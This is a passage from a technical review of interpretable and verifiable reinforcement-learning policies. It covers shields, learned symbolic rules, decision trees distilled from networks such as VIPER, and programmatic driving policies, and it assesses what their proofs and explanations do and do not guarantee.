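The shield g is a symbolic policy that divides the states into regions and applies a simple linear formula in each, which makes it quick to verify. REVEL starts with a safe, hand-written shield, then repeats three steps. It first trains a network to imitate the shield. Next it improves the network by reinforcement learning, with the shield ready to intervene. Finally it looks for a new shield that imitates the improved policy as closely as possible and is still provably safe, adding regions where they help. Every policy along the way is safe, because safety depends only on the shield and the invariant.

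Anderson and colleagues compared REVEL with two standard learning methods on ten control problems. Both standard methods broke the safety rules during training on eight of the ten. The one designed for safe exploration broke them an average of 673 times per run while learning to follow another car. REVEL earned about as much reward as the other standard method, or more, on seven problems. It also beat a fixed shield on four problems, two of them by a wide margin. But REVEL needed extra computing time to build its shields, which took up an average of 87% of its time on eight of the problems. On one problem, building shields took seven hours, compared with 16 minutes for training the network.

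Anderson and colleagues chose symbolic shields for REVEL because computers can verify them efficiently, and did not test whether people could read them. REVEL therefore supports the case that Garnelo and colleagues made for symbolic rules in 2016, though they did not have efficient verification in mind.

The guarantee also depends on a worst-case model of the environment. Anderson and colleagues wrote this model by hand for each problem and kept it fixed during learning, which they list as a limitation. The braking shield assumes that the car can slow by 8 m/s every second. If a wet road halves this, the car needs 112.5 m to stop from 30 m/s, but the shield still does not brake until the obstacle is less than 60 m away. The car then hits the obstacle at about 21 m/s, even though every step of the proof was valid. A designer could assume a wet road instead, but the car would then brake earlier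 than necessary on dry roads.

### What people still have to understand

If a computer has proved that a policy has a required property, such as never causing a collision, explaining the policy's decisions seems unnecessary. The braking shield supports this view because it dealt with two faults that nobody had to find or explain.

The usual objection to verification is that someone still has to write the specification and understand it. Anderson and colleagues themselves warn that correct safety specifications are hard to write and that inexpert users may feel safer than they are. For example, a car could satisfy the specification "the car brakes whenever an obstacle is within 10 m at 15 m/s or more" and still hit the obstacle, because it needs more than 10 m to stop at that speed. Experiments have also found that people often misjudge which behaviour a formal specification allows.

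This reply is right, but it does not mean that the network has to be readable. People have to understand the specification and the model of the environment, and these can be far shorter than the policy. "Never hit the obstacle" is easy to understand, and v²/16 takes one line. How much people have to understand depends on whether the specification is about actions or outcomes. If it lists the right action for each kind of situation, whoever writes it has to foresee every situation that matters. A specification about outcomes avoids this, but it needs a model of how the world responds, and the model may be wrong. Such a specification can also omit something that everyone took for granted, such as that the car should move, since a car that never moves will never hit a stationary obstacle.

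Explanation remains useful whether a proof fails or succeeds. When a proof fails, an engineer can learn from a counterexample that the car does not brake at 30 m/s with an obstacle 40 m ahead. To repair the network itself, the engineer would also need to know that the two speed terms cancel above 20 m/s, which the counterexample does not show. A bank that proved its policy never lowers a score because of a higher income would still owe a refused applicant the reasons for the refusal.

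## Agents that learn symbolic rules directly

REVEL starts from a hand-written shield, but Garnelo and colleagues wanted an agent to learn its symbolic policy from raw pixels, without help from an opaque network that already plays the game.

### The prototype of 2016

In the test game, the agent is a plus sign that moves up, down, left or right. It gains 1 point for reaching a cross and loses 1 point for reaching a circle, and the object then disappears. Some versions contain only circles. In two versions, the objects form the same grid every time, and in the other two they appear in random places.

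To find the objects, Garnelo and colleagues used an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress images and then reconstruct them. They trained it on 5,000 randomly generated images of the game's shapes, without labeling the shapes. On a new frame, the program keeps the pixels where the autoencoder responds most strongly, ideally one per object. It gives two objects the same type if their response patterns are similar enough, using a threshold the researchers set by hand.

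A tracker then has to work out which object in one frame is which object in the next. It scores each possible match by

L = w₁ · 1/(1 + d) + w₂ · T + w₃ · 1/(1 + ΔN)

where d is the distance between the two positions, T is the learned probability of a change from the one type to the other, and ΔN is the difference in the number of neighbours. The researchers chose the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ themselves. A candidate one unit away scores 1/2 on the first term, and one four units away scores 1/5.

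The program now describes the game by how objects have moved relative to each other, and ignores pairs that are far apart. It learns a separate table of Q-values for each pair of object types i and j, such as the agent and a cross:

Q_ij(s, a) ← Q_ij(s, a) + α · (r + γ · max Q_ij(s′, a′) − Q_ij(s, a))

This is ordinary Q-learning, except that the state s covers only the relation between two objects. (In the 2016 paper's formula, γ multiplies a bracket containing both the maximum and the old estimate. This is probably a mistake, because the agent would then not discount later rewards.) For each possible move, the agent adds up the Q-values from all the tables that apply, then takes the move with the highest total.

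Suppose there is a circle directly above the agent and a cross directly above the circle. With γ = 0.9, fully trained tables would contain roughly these values:

| Move | Value from the cross | Value from the circle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0.90 | −1.00 | −0.10 |
| Left | 0.73 | 0 | 0.73 |
| Right | 0.73 | 0 | 0.73 |
| Down | 0.73 | 0 | 0.73 |

The table shows why the agent does not move up, but it is harder to see what the agent will do next. If it breaks the tie by moving down, the cross is three squares above it and the circle two. Moving up now has the highest total, 0.81, because the value from the cross is calculated as if the agent will continue straight up, and the value from the circle as if it will turn aside in time, though it cannot do both. The agent then moves back up and faces the same tie again.

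Garnelo and colleagues trained 20 agents for up to 1,000 rounds of 100 steps each. When the objects were placed randomly, about 70% of the objects their agents collected were crosses. DQN, a standard method that learns Q-values with a neural network, stayed at about 50%, which is chance. On the fixed grid, DQN reached 100% by learning to move down diagonally, while their agents again reached only about 70%. When trained on the grid and then tested with randomly placed objects, their agents also reached about 70%, and DQN again did no better than chance.

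The prototype therefore quickly learned something more general than DQN did. The comparison somewhat favours the prototype, because its autoencoder had already seen 5,000 images that are not counted in the training curves. The researchers also built in assumptions that suit this game, for example that objects persist and that only nearby ones matter. They accepted that DQN might eventually learn the random version with more training.

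The evidence for transparency is weaker. In the abstract, the researchers credit the system with "a set of symbolic rules that are easily comprehensible to humans", but the system produces tables of numbers. A person can infer from the tables that the agent approaches crosses and avoids circles, but the program never outputs that rule. The researchers also did not test whether anyone could predict the agent's moves from the tables. They suggested using inductive logic programming, a family of methods that learn logical rules from examples, as a next step.

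### Clauses with adjustable weights

Delfosse, Dhami and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable and Explainable Logical Policies via Neurally Guided Symbolic Abstraction*, describe an agent called NUDGE whose policy consists of rules that people can read. In one of its games, the agent has to collect a key. A rule for this game is:

right(agent) ← type(O1, agent), type(O2, key), not has_key(O1), on_right(O2, O1)

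Logicians call this a clause. The part before the arrow follows if all the conditions after it hold. Here, the agent should go right if it does not have the key and the key is to its right. O1 and O2 can stand for any objects, so one clause covers every position of the key.

Such clauses are hard to learn by the usual methods, because training a network makes many small changes to its weights, but a clause is either in the policy or not. Differentiable logic avoids this problem by using continuous values for both the truth of facts and the choice of clauses.

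The facts come from an object detector, and NUDGE gives each one a value between 0 and 1. In the simplest form of soft inference, the program multiplies the values of a clause's conditions. If the four conditions above have values of 0.95, 0.9, 1 and 0.8, the clause supports going right with a strength of 0.684. When several clauses support the same action, NUDGE uses roughly the highest of their strengths.

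The policy has a fixed number of slots for clauses, and each slot divides its weight among all the candidates. A standard formula called softmax converts the candidates' scores into weights, so three candidates with scores of 2, 0 and 0 get about 79%, 11% and 11%. Reinforcement learning then raises the scores of clauses that lead to more reward. These soft rules are easier to read when the final weight in each slot is concentrated on one clause. With scores of 5, 0 and 0, the first clause has almost 99% of the weight, and a reader can treat it as the only one. At 79%, someone who reads only the top clause misses about a fifth of the slot's weight.

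The number of possible clauses grows exponentially with the number of objects and relations, so NUDGE uses a neural policy that has already learned the game to narrow the search for candidates. It starts from very short clauses, adds one condition at a time, and keeps the versions whose actions best match the network's. It then trains the weights of the remaining clauses on the game's reward. The finished agent does not use the network to choose actions, but the search may discard a good rule that the network never learned to follow.

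Delfosse and colleagues tested NUDGE on two Atari games and on three games they designed to require reasoning about objects. They report that it outperformed purely neural agents and handled different starting positions and problem sizes well. They also distinguish reading the rules from explaining a decision, which NUDGE does by calculating how strongly each fact influenced it. This resembles a saliency map, but the result is a statement such as "the key is on the right" instead of a bright patch on the screen.

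Ma, Zhuang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Symbolic Rules for Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, avoid a list of candidates by building each rule as a chain of relations. One of their tests was the first room of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to fetch a key and then leave through a door. Their agent learned this clause:

Move(man, door) ← WithObject(man, key), KeyToDoor(key, door)

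The program stores each relation as a matrix of zeros and ones, with a row and a column for every object. When the man has the key, the WithObject matrix has a 1 in the row for the man and the column for the key. The KeyToDoor matrix has a 1 in the row for the key and the column for the door. Multiplying the two matrices joins the relations wherever they share an object. The entry for the man and the door becomes 1 × 1 = 1 because the key links them. If the man does not have the key, the entry is 0 and the clause does not support going to the door.

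The agent also has to learn which relations to chain together. At each step of the chain, a network gives every relation an attention weight. Suppose it gives WithObject a weight of 0.9 at the first step and KeyToDoor 0.8 at the second, and gives chains of two steps a weight of 0.9. The clause then has a confidence of 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.648. Ma and colleagues print the clauses with the highest confidence.

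In Montezuma's Revenge, their agent needed about 1.8 million steps to learn to open the door, the same as a neural agent without rules. The rules helped much more in a world of toy blocks. Ma and colleagues trained agents to stack, unstack and place blocks when there were only four of them, then tested the agents with seven:

| Task with seven blocks | Learned chains | Rules from human templates | Plain network | Best possible |
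|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unstack all the blocks | 0.864 | 0.855 | 0.762 | 0.880 |
| Stack all the blocks | 0.826 | 0.791 | −0.923 | 0.880 |
| Put one given block on another | 0.798 | 0.839 | −0.980 | 0.860 |

The plain network had been almost perfect at stacking four blocks. A rule about "the block on top" applies to any number of blocks, the kind of generality Garnelo and colleagues had hoped for.

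The clauses are a less satisfactory account of the policy. Under one of them, the agent should move block X onto Z if X is at the top of a stack and sits on Y, which sits on Z. This only makes sense if Z is the floor, since otherwise Y is in the way. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the extracted rules are not always true and that a person has to select them. They counted a method as interpretable if it could present the rules it had learned, even if those rules did not predict what the agent does. Another network turns the output of the rules into a value for each action, and the attention weights can change from one state to the next. The printed clauses are therefore evidence about what influenced the agent, but nobody could use them to work through its policy by hand.

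### Trees trained by reward

A printed decision tree shows an agent's whole policy. People usually train a neural policy first and then distill it into a tree. Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024) instead train the tree directly on the reward, using a method they call SYMPOL, which they describe in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*.

SYMPOL trains a decision tree with policy gradients, which adjust a policy so that actions become more likely if they turn out better than expected. Trees are hard to adjust this way because a small change to a threshold often seems to have no effect. For example, if a car's speed is 20.5 m/s, the test "is the speed above 20?" gives the same answer when the threshold moves to 20.1. SYMPOL therefore passes the difference of 0.5 through a smooth curve, which gives 0.62, and then rounds this to 1. The agent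 acts on the rounded value, but SYMPOL calculates updates as if there had been no rounding, so the updates reflect that a higher threshold would have lowered the 0.62. The agent acts on an ordinary tree throughout training, so it needs no later conversion, which could change the policy.

The trees averaged 50.5 nodes after Marton and colleagues pruned redundant branches. On CartPole, the trees matched neural policies at the maximum score of 500, and on a continuous version of Mountain Car they scored 94 against 95. They fell well short in Lunar Lander, averaging −57 against the neural policy's 241, although trees the researchers distilled from networks did worse still. On several tasks in small grid worlds, where the inputs are categories such as "wall" or "lava", the trees did at least as well as the networks.

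Marton and colleagues suggest that trees may not be ideal for physical relationships. In the braking policy, for example, the rule for speeds up to 20 m/s is a one-line formula, which is to brake when d is below 2v − 10. Each test in a SYMPOL tree compares a single quantity with a fixed number, so the tree can only approximate this sloping boundary in steps. It would brake under 13 m at speeds below 12 m/s, under 17 m at speeds from 12 to 14 m/s, and so on. A closer fit needs more steps and makes the tree longer.

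Marton and colleagues' best evidence for transparency comes from DistShift, a grid world where the agent has to get past lava to a goal. The lava and the goal stayed in the same places throughout training, and the agent solved the task every time. But its decision tree had no rule about the goal. Its rules were to keep an empty square on the agent's left, which amounts to following the wall, and not to step into lava. The researchers concluded from the tree that the agent had not learned the task, then confirmed this by moving the goal and the lava, after which the agent got stuck. When they retrained it with random positions, the new tree's rules were to avoid lava and walls and to walk to the goal.

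Langosco and colleagues had found the same kind of fault in CoinRun by moving the coin. In DistShift, someone could find it by reading the policy before running any further tests. Neural policies also had the fault, but it did not show in their scores. Finding the fault was easier than it would be in practice, because the designers of DistShift had built the environment to provoke this sort of failure, and Marton and colleagues were looking for one.

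### Adding rules together

Large trees are hard to read partly because the meaning of each test depends on all the tests above it. An alternative is a flat list of if-then rules, each of which adds or subtracts a fixed amount. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretable Reinforcement Learning via Rule Ensembles*, estimate Q-values in this way:

Q(s, a) = β₁ · φ₁(s) + β₂ · φ₂(s) + … + β_k · φ_k(s)

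Each φ is 1 if its rule's conditions hold in state s and 0 otherwise, and β is the rule's weight. Every action has its own list of rules. As the agent learns, the method repeatedly drops the rule with the smallest weight, searches for a more useful one and recalculates all the weights.

Some of the results are easy to understand. In Mountain Car, an underpowered car has to rock in a valley to build up enough speed to climb out. One learned rule subtracts 28.2 from the value of accelerating to the right whenever the car is not moving to the right. Accelerating to the right then would waste the momentum the car gains by rolling back.

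Reading a single rule is riskier when several apply. In blackjack, one learned rule lowers the value of sticking by 0.538 if the dealer shows at least 9 and the player has at most 20. Yang and colleagues take this to suggest that a player with 20 might do better to draw another card. But another rule adds 0.349 to the value of sticking on 20 or more, further rules affect both options, and the agent's choice depends only on the totals. A reader can add up the rules' effects for one hand, so single decisions are easy to explain, but predicting the whole policy requires tracking every combination of rules.

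With ten rules per action, the method roughly equalled the best of four standard methods in most of seven environments. The paper calls some of these results wins, but the differences are usually much smaller than the variation between runs. The exception was Taxi, a task of picking up and delivering passengers, where the rules averaged −21.5 and an ordinary Q-table averaged 10.6. Adding rules did not reliably help. In Mountain Car, ten rules per action earned more reward than 20 or 50.

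In a later system, rules choose the actions and a neural network, the critic, estimates the value of states. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural+Symbolic Approaches for Interpretable Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning*, report that it matched or exceeded representative methods, including other symbolic ones, in seven environments. SYMPOL and NUDGE also pair a symbolic policy with a neural critic. An explanation based on the rules is faithful, since the rules produce the action, but it does not show why one action is better than another, because that judgement came from the critic.

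### Rules that a language model writes

A designer could also ask a language model to write the rules. In *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making*, Emunds, Blüml and colleagues (2026) do this with a system called NEXUS. They argue that rules for every joystick movement would be too numerous to read, so their rules choose only between skills, such as surfacing for air or shooting enemies in the submarine game Seaquest. A separate neural network for each skill controls the movements.

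The language model receives the game's manual and a description of the objects that the program can detect. It proposes skills, writes a reward function for each, and writes the rules for choosing between them as short pieces of code. In the fully symbolic version, the rules cannot overlap, so a reader can trace every choice of skill to exactly one rule. Emunds and colleagues point out that such rules can become unwieldy when several skills are appropriate, for example when oxygen is low and an enemy is close. They therefore also built a hybrid in which several rules can apply at once. When this happens, a learned Q-function chooses among the permitted skills, so the final choice again depends on a network's output.

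Standard agents in Seaquest mostly learned to shoot enemies, which earns points. NEXUS agents learned the various skills more evenly. This is partly expected, since NEXUS rewarded each skill separately, while the standard agents received only the game's score. Emunds and colleagues also report that NEXUS agents were competitive with neural ones, exploited flaws in the reward less often, and coped better when the researchers simplified the games. Many neural agents play much worse when the enemies are removed from Seaquest, even though this should make the game easier.

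Unlike the other agents in this section, the fully symbolic version does not learn its rules. A language model derives them from the manual, and playing the game does not correct them if the manual is misleading. The rules also do not show how the agent carries out a skill. An observer could learn from them that the submarine surfaced because its oxygen was low, but not why it steered into a shark on the way up.

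In *BlendRL*, Shindo and colleagues (2025) combine a neural policy with a symbolic one and report that the combination outperformed purely neural and purely symbolic agents in Atari games. This result suggests that agents still perform worse when they rely on rules alone. But if the network contributes to an action, the rules no longer fully explain that action.

### The Pong player that watched its opponent

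The most persuasive case for readable concepts comes from Pong, in which two players hit a ball back and forth with paddles. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues described it in 2024 in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*. A concept bottleneck is a layer of named quantities that all information must pass through before it can affect the action. In their agents, one stage lists the objects on the screen, and another calculates relations between them, such as the distance from the paddle to the ball. A decision tree distilled from a network then uses these quantities to choose the action.

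The concepts showed that the Pong agent was relying on the position of its opponent's paddle instead of the ball's. The game's built-in opponent moves its paddle to follow the ball, so the paddle's height is nearly as good a guide as the ball's. The agent could therefore win consistently, and its score did not reveal the problem. Ordinary neural agents had learned to do the same, and they played far worse when the researchers hid the opponent. The fault had gone unnoticed even though Pong had been a standard test for years.

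To fix this, the researchers only had to remove the opponent's paddle from the concepts the agent could use and retrain it. The new agent had to follow the ball, and it could play whether or not the opponent was visible. Langosco and colleagues, by contrast, had to change the training levels to correct the CoinRun agent. A network that takes in the whole screen has no single input for the opponent's paddle that an engineer could disconnect.

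A person still had to decide that the agent should ignore the opponent's paddle. That choice was fairly clear in Pong, but a good player might have a legitimate reason to watch the opponent, such as aiming for the part of the court the opponent cannot reach. Removing the concept also prevents the agent from using that strategy.

### Who names the objects

All of these policies need symbols, and the main objection to them concerns where the symbols come from. Garnelo and colleagues noted that the symbols of classical AI have meaning only to their designers, and called the lack of a connection to real data a major obstacle. Their autoencoder worked in a game with three shapes on a plain background, but they expected richer images to need a much better network.

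Most of the later work avoids the problem. Ma and colleagues assume an oracle that correctly determines from the screen whether each fact is true. Emunds and colleagues give their agents the list of objects directly, so that their results do not depend on any particular detector. NUDGE relies on an object detector for its input. These are reasonable ways to study rules in isolation, but they do not show how well the complete system would work with camera images.

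A rule cannot be more reliable than the facts it receives. Suppose a car follows the rule "brake if a pedestrian is within 30 m", but its detector mistakes a pedestrian for a signpost. The car does not brake. Its record correctly shows that it detected no pedestrian within 30 m, which explains why the rule did not apply, but an investigator needs to know why the detector failed, and the detector is an opaque neural network. Small error rates also add up. If a clause depends on four facts, and the detector gets each right 98% of the time with independent errors, all four are right only about 92% of the time. A formal proof about the rules likewise holds only when the facts are correct.

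The objection also applies to the 2016 argument itself, because if opacity makes neural networks unsuitable wherever decisions must be verifiable, it should rule out the neural half of the hybrid too. Garnelo and colleagues could reply that the two halves need different kinds of check. Whether a picture contains a pedestrian has a right answer, so engineers can measure how often the detector is wrong. Whether the car should brake now is much harder to check, because the answer depends on what happens later. Splitting the system limits the opaque part to the question that engineers know how to test. This is an advantage over a network that goes straight from pixels to the brake, although measuring the detector's error rate does not explain how it perceives.

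People also usually supply the vocabulary. Ma and colleagues chose six locations and six relations for Montezuma's Revenge. One relation, KeyToDoor, means that the key is needed to open the door, which is a large part of what a player has to discover. Their clause about the door is readable largely because they had already written down the idea it expresses. A fixed vocabulary also limits what an agent can learn. An agent with no word for a wet road cannot learn to brake earlier on one, however many times it crashes in training. Some methods let the program invent its own relations, but Delfosse and colleagues note that these have no stated meaning and can make the policy hard to interpret. The chess concepts that Schut and colleagues found in AlphaZero raise the same difficulty, since nobody had words for them.

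How much this matters depends on the task. CartPole and Mountain Car provide positions and speeds that a calibrated instrument can measure, and a short rule over such quantities is about as transparent as a policy can be. The same is true of the braking policy if a reliable sensor measures d. If a network has to estimate d from a camera image, the two-clause rule is just as easy to read, but it describes only the last and simplest step of the decision.

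## Extracting trees and programs from a trained network

Neural networks learn well from reward, so a designer who wants a symbolic policy can train a network first and then distil it into a decision tree or short program that imitates its choices. Imitation is easier than learning from reward because the trained network gives an action for any state the designer queries, while the reward does not show which step was a mistake. SYMPOL instead trained its trees from scratch, without a network to imitate.

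If distillation works, opacity matters less than Garnelo and colleagues thought, because engineers could train an opaque network and deploy only a readable imitation of it.

### How VIPER copies a network

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, describe a method called VIPER that turns a network into a decision tree. The obvious approach is to record the network at work and fit a tree to the recording. But imitators that learn only from states the network has visited do worse, as Kohler and colleagues found. VIPER therefore borrows a loop from an earlier method called DAgger:

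1. The network plays several games, and VIPER records every state together with the network's action.
2. CART, a standard algorithm, fits a decision tree to the record.
3. The tree plays several games. For every state it reaches, VIPER adds the action that the network would have taken there.
4. CART fits a new tree to the enlarged record, and steps 3 and 4 repeat.

At the end, VIPER keeps the tree that did best in testing. For the Atari game Pong, Bastani and colleagues ran 80 rounds of ten games each.

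DAgger treats every disagreement between tree and network alike. VIPER adds a weight for each state:

weight(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a)

V(s) is the expected total future reward from state s under the network's own policy. The second term is the Q-value of the worst action available there. The weight is therefore the most expected reward that a single wrong action could lose. Suppose a car at 20 m/s has an obstacle 26 m ahead, and braking has a Q-value of 90 while keeping speed has a Q-value of −100. The weight is 190. On an open road, where keeping speed has a Q-value of 95 and braking 94, the weight is 1. VIPER samples training states in proportion to their weights, so the first state appears in CART's training data about 190 times as often as the second, and CART will sacrifice accuracy on the open road to fit the correct action near the obstacle.

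Bastani and colleagues use a corridor to show why a student policy should not be judged simply by how often it agrees with the policy it imitates. In a version with numbers filled in, the agent has 30 steps. A door near the left end leads to a prize of 30 points, and a prize of 29.5 points lies at the right end. The best policy is to walk left and go through the door. A student that always walks left agrees with this policy everywhere except at the door, but it walks past the door and earns nothing, while a student that always walks right disagrees almost everywhere and earns 29.5 points.

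The weight only roughly indicates how harmful a mistake would be, because it depends on the worst available action, which may not be the one the student would choose. In this corridor, trying to go through a door where there isn't one ends the run, so every ordinary square has a weight of 30 and the weights don't help. With only two actions, such as braking and not braking, the wrong action is always the worst one, so this problem doesn't arise. Some networks output only a probability for each action. VIPER then uses the logarithm of the probability as a Q-value, so the weight measures how much more probability the network gives one action than another, which may differ from how harmful a mistake would be.

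The weights lead to a better guarantee than DAgger's. After enough rounds, with high probability, one of the students satisfies

student's reward ≥ teacher's reward − T · ε − c

where T is the number of steps in a run and c is a term that stays roughly constant as runs get longer. The error ε is the average weighted disagreement per step that the best available student would have on the collected states. DAgger's bound uses the unweighted rate of disagreement and multiplies it by the largest possible cost of one mistake. Take a run of 200 steps worth 1 point each, in which a single mistake can forfeit everything, and a student that disagrees with the teacher 1% of the time. DAgger's bound allows a loss of 200 × 200 × 0.01 = 400 points, which is useless because the whole run is worth 200. If the student disagrees only where a mistake costs at most 2 points, ε is at most 0.02, and the new bound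 allows a loss of only 4 points plus c.

Bastani and colleagues prove the guarantee for students whose training problem is convex. Training a decision tree is not a convex problem, so the guarantee does not cover VIPER's trees. Bastani and colleagues call the method a heuristic in that case. The guarantee also concerns only reward, so a student that perfectly imitates an unsafe teacher would satisfy it.

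### What a computer could check about the trees

The trees performed about as well as their teachers:

| Task | Nodes in the tree | Tree's score | Network's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, moving right | 3 | 200 | 200 |
| Toy Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 |
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 |
| Half-cheetah, a simulated running robot | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

The first three scores are the highest possible. Without the weights, DAgger needed a tree of 7,967 nodes to play Atari Pong perfectly, ten times as many as VIPER needed.

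The Pong network took the screen as input, but the tree received the position and velocity of the ball and the motion of its own paddle. These inputs leave out the opponent's paddle, so the tree could not depend on it directly, unlike the agents that Delfosse and colleagues examined.

Bastani and colleagues did not have an exact model of how Atari Pong behaves, so they could not prove that the tree always wins. Instead, they checked its robustness, which is how far the inputs can change before the action does. This is easy for a tree because each leaf covers a box of states. Suppose a tree brakes for obstacles closer than 13 m at speeds under 12 m/s, and closer than 17 m at speeds from 12 to 14 m/s. At 11 m/s with an obstacle 15 m ahead, it does not brake. The distance would have to fall by 2 m to reach the first braking box, or the speed would have to rise by 1 m/s to reach the second. The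 decision therefore stays the same if each input changes by less than 1. A computer repeats this calculation for every leaf with a different action and takes the smallest result.

For the Pong tree, this took just under 2.9 seconds in each of five randomly chosen states. Bastani and colleagues also trained a separate network on the same inputs and ran Reluplex, Katz and colleagues' verifier for neural networks. Reluplex took 12, 136, 641 and 649 seconds for four of the states and had not finished the fifth after an hour, even though it only had to find the answer to within 0.1, while the tree's answers were accurate to within 0.00001. The comparison covers only five states and one network, and verifiers for networks have become much faster since 2018. The tree was faster because a computer can go through its leaves one by one, which is still not possible for all the cases of a large network.

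Toy Pong allowed a stronger result. The player has a paddle at the bottom of the screen and walls on the other three sides, and loses if the ball gets past the paddle. Bastani and colleagues wanted to prove that the 31-node tree never loses. The screen is 20 units high and they assumed that the ball moves vertically by at least 1 unit per step, so a ball that starts in the top half must be back there within 40 steps unless the paddle misses it. If the ball returns from every possible start in the top half, it will keep returning, and the tree will never lose. The ball's motion and the tree's choices follow linear formulas within each region of states, so 40 steps of play can be written as one large formula that an automatic solver can check.

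The tree had played perfectly in 50 test games, but the solver found a counterexample. When the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it. Bastani and colleagues examined the counterexample, found a region where the tree took a clearly poor action, and added one node at the top of the tree to choose a safer one. The solver then proved that the repaired tree never loses. Lengthening the paddle by one unit also fixed the problem. Each check took under five seconds.

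This is close to what Garnelo and colleagues hoped symbolic policies would allow. People found a fault, located it in the policy, corrected it by hand and then obtained a proof. The correction added a single node, and the network could not have been repaired that way.

The proofs for cart-pole covered less. The solver showed that the pole stays up for the first ten steps, using a linear approximation of the physics. When König and colleagues ran a longer test of 200 steps, no tree with a high reward passed. Bastani and colleagues also tried to prove that a cart-pole tree was stable, meaning that the pole and cart settle at the target, but found that both the tree and its teacher were unstable. The reward had only required the pole to stay above a certain height. They had to distil a new tree from a controller based on classical control theory, and could then prove stability for starts very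 close to the target.

### Why the proof does not carry over to the network

The toy Pong counterexample did not occur in the original network. Bastani and colleagues mention this in a footnote and add that they had no way of knowing whether the network had other faults. Because the tree and the network can behave differently, the later proof that the tree never loses does not apply to the network. Engineers can rely on the proof if they install the tree, but not if they keep the network because it scores slightly better and show a regulator the tree.

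High agreement does not close the gap. Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, distilled networks that steer a team of simulated drones on a grid. With five drones, their trees chose the network's action in 97.9% of test states. A verifier put the chance of a collision under the trees at 0.3%, well below the limit of 1%. To carry this result over to the networks, they derived a worst-case bound:

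network's risk ≤ tree's risk + (number of steps) × (rate of disagreement)

With 200 steps and a disagreement rate of 2.1%, the bound is 0.003 + 200 × 0.021, or about 4.2. A probability can't exceed 1, so the bound rules out nothing, and Farooq and Iqbal call it "vacuous". If disagreements were independent, the tree and the network would choose the same action at all 200 steps in only about 1.4% of runs.

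Farooq and Iqbal therefore simulated the networks themselves, over 10,000 runs, and found collisions in 0.2%. This is useful evidence, but it comes from testing the networks, which they could have done without the trees. The verified model and the simulation agreed less closely on other properties. For example, the drones captured all their targets in 43.8% of runs according to the verified model and 48.2% in the simulation.

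Even the result for the trees is weaker than a usual proof, because the model of how neighbouring drones behave came from sample runs. For seven drones, Farooq and Iqbal estimate that errors in this model could add up to 1.68 percentage points. They describe the total as still well below the 1% limit, but an error of 1.68 points would exceed that limit by itself.

### Trees that only a machine can take in

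The half-cheetah tree has 4,879 leaves, far too many for a person to keep track of, though a computer can. Checking one state in DAgger's Pong tree, which is nearly as large, took 36 to 40 seconds. The drone trees had about 1,800 branching points each, and Farooq and Iqbal leave checking them to the verifier. For human auditors, they suggest extracting fragments of 8 to 15 nodes that lead to likely collisions.

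Bastani and colleagues set out to make policies verifiable and make no claim that people can read the larger trees. The case that their work supports is the one for REVEL's shields, which is that symbolic policies suit automatic checking. (How to measure readability, by size or otherwise, is a separate matter.)

Smaller trees often earn less reward or copy the network less faithfully. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026), trees with at most 1,024 leaves matched their teachers on most tasks but earned much less on half-cheetah and on Walker2D, a simulated walking robot, probably because of the limit on leaves. On Lunar Lander the tree did better than its teacher, perhaps because the simpler policy generalised better. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (Dmitruka and Freivalds, 2026) describes a tree of only 199 nodes, distilled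 from a network that reconfigures substations. Its first split tests which busbar a particular piece of equipment is connected to, which an engineer can understand at once, but the tree picked the network's preferred action in only 78.3% of test states. Its choice was nearly always among the network's top three, so many of the disagreements may be harmless, but an explanation taken from the tree would be wrong about the network's choice in more than a fifth of those states.

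Fidelity depends on more than size. A forest of 100 trees with about 190,000 nodes in total imitated the same power-grid network less well than the single small tree. The choice of inputs can matter more. The drone trees agreed with the network in 78.2% of cases when given the drones' raw observations, and in 97.9% when given measurements that Farooq and Iqbal designed for the task, such as the distance to the nearest target. Saulières reports that MoËT, a later method that divides the states among several trees, is more faithful than VIPER and earns more reward.

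### Searching for a program that drives

A program can contain a formula that a tree can only approximate in steps. In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) searched for short programs that drive a car in TORCS, a racing simulator. The car has 29 sensors, and the policy controls its acceleration and steering.

They first defined a small language with sensor readings, constants, arithmetic and if-then-else. Almost all programs in such a language are useless, so they also wrote a sketch, a template that every candidate must fit. Their sketch lets the program switch between PID controllers, the standard devices for keeping a room at a set temperature or a motor at a set speed. A PID controller measures the error, which is the difference between the target and the current reading. It then adds three terms, proportional to the current error,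 the sum of recent errors, and how fast the reading is changing.

The search found this program for acceleration on Aalborg, a difficult track:

- If the car is within 0.001 of the centre line, set the target engine speed to 0.44. Otherwise set it to 0.40.
- Acceleration = 3.97 × (current error) + 0.01 × (sum of the last five errors) + 48.79 × (previous engine speed − current engine speed).

Suppose the car is on the centre line and its engine speed has been 0.30 for a while. The error is 0.14, so the acceleration is 3.97 × 0.14 + 0.01 × 0.70 + 0, or about 0.56. If the engine speed has just risen from 0.30 to 0.31, the last term contributes −0.49 and the acceleration falls to about 0.04. The program therefore accelerates to bring the engine speed up to the target, but reduces the acceleration as soon as the engine speed starts to rise.

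An engineer who knows PID controllers can understand this program in a minute and see that it ignores 27 of the 29 sensors. The reason the target depends on whether the car is almost exactly on the centre line is less obvious. Verma and colleagues describe their programs as readable by construction and say that interpretability is hard to demonstrate by experiment, so they did not test it on people.

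The search needs a network to guide it. It enumerates program templates and adjusts their constants until the program's actions are close to the network's. It then runs the program for a lap, records the network's actions for the situations that arise, and tests similar programs on the enlarged record. Without the network, the search found a program that took more than twice as long per lap on the easier of two tracks, and in the 12 hours allowed it found none that could finish the harder track, Aalborg. Without the sketch, or without the added situations from the program's own laps, no program completed a lap on either track.

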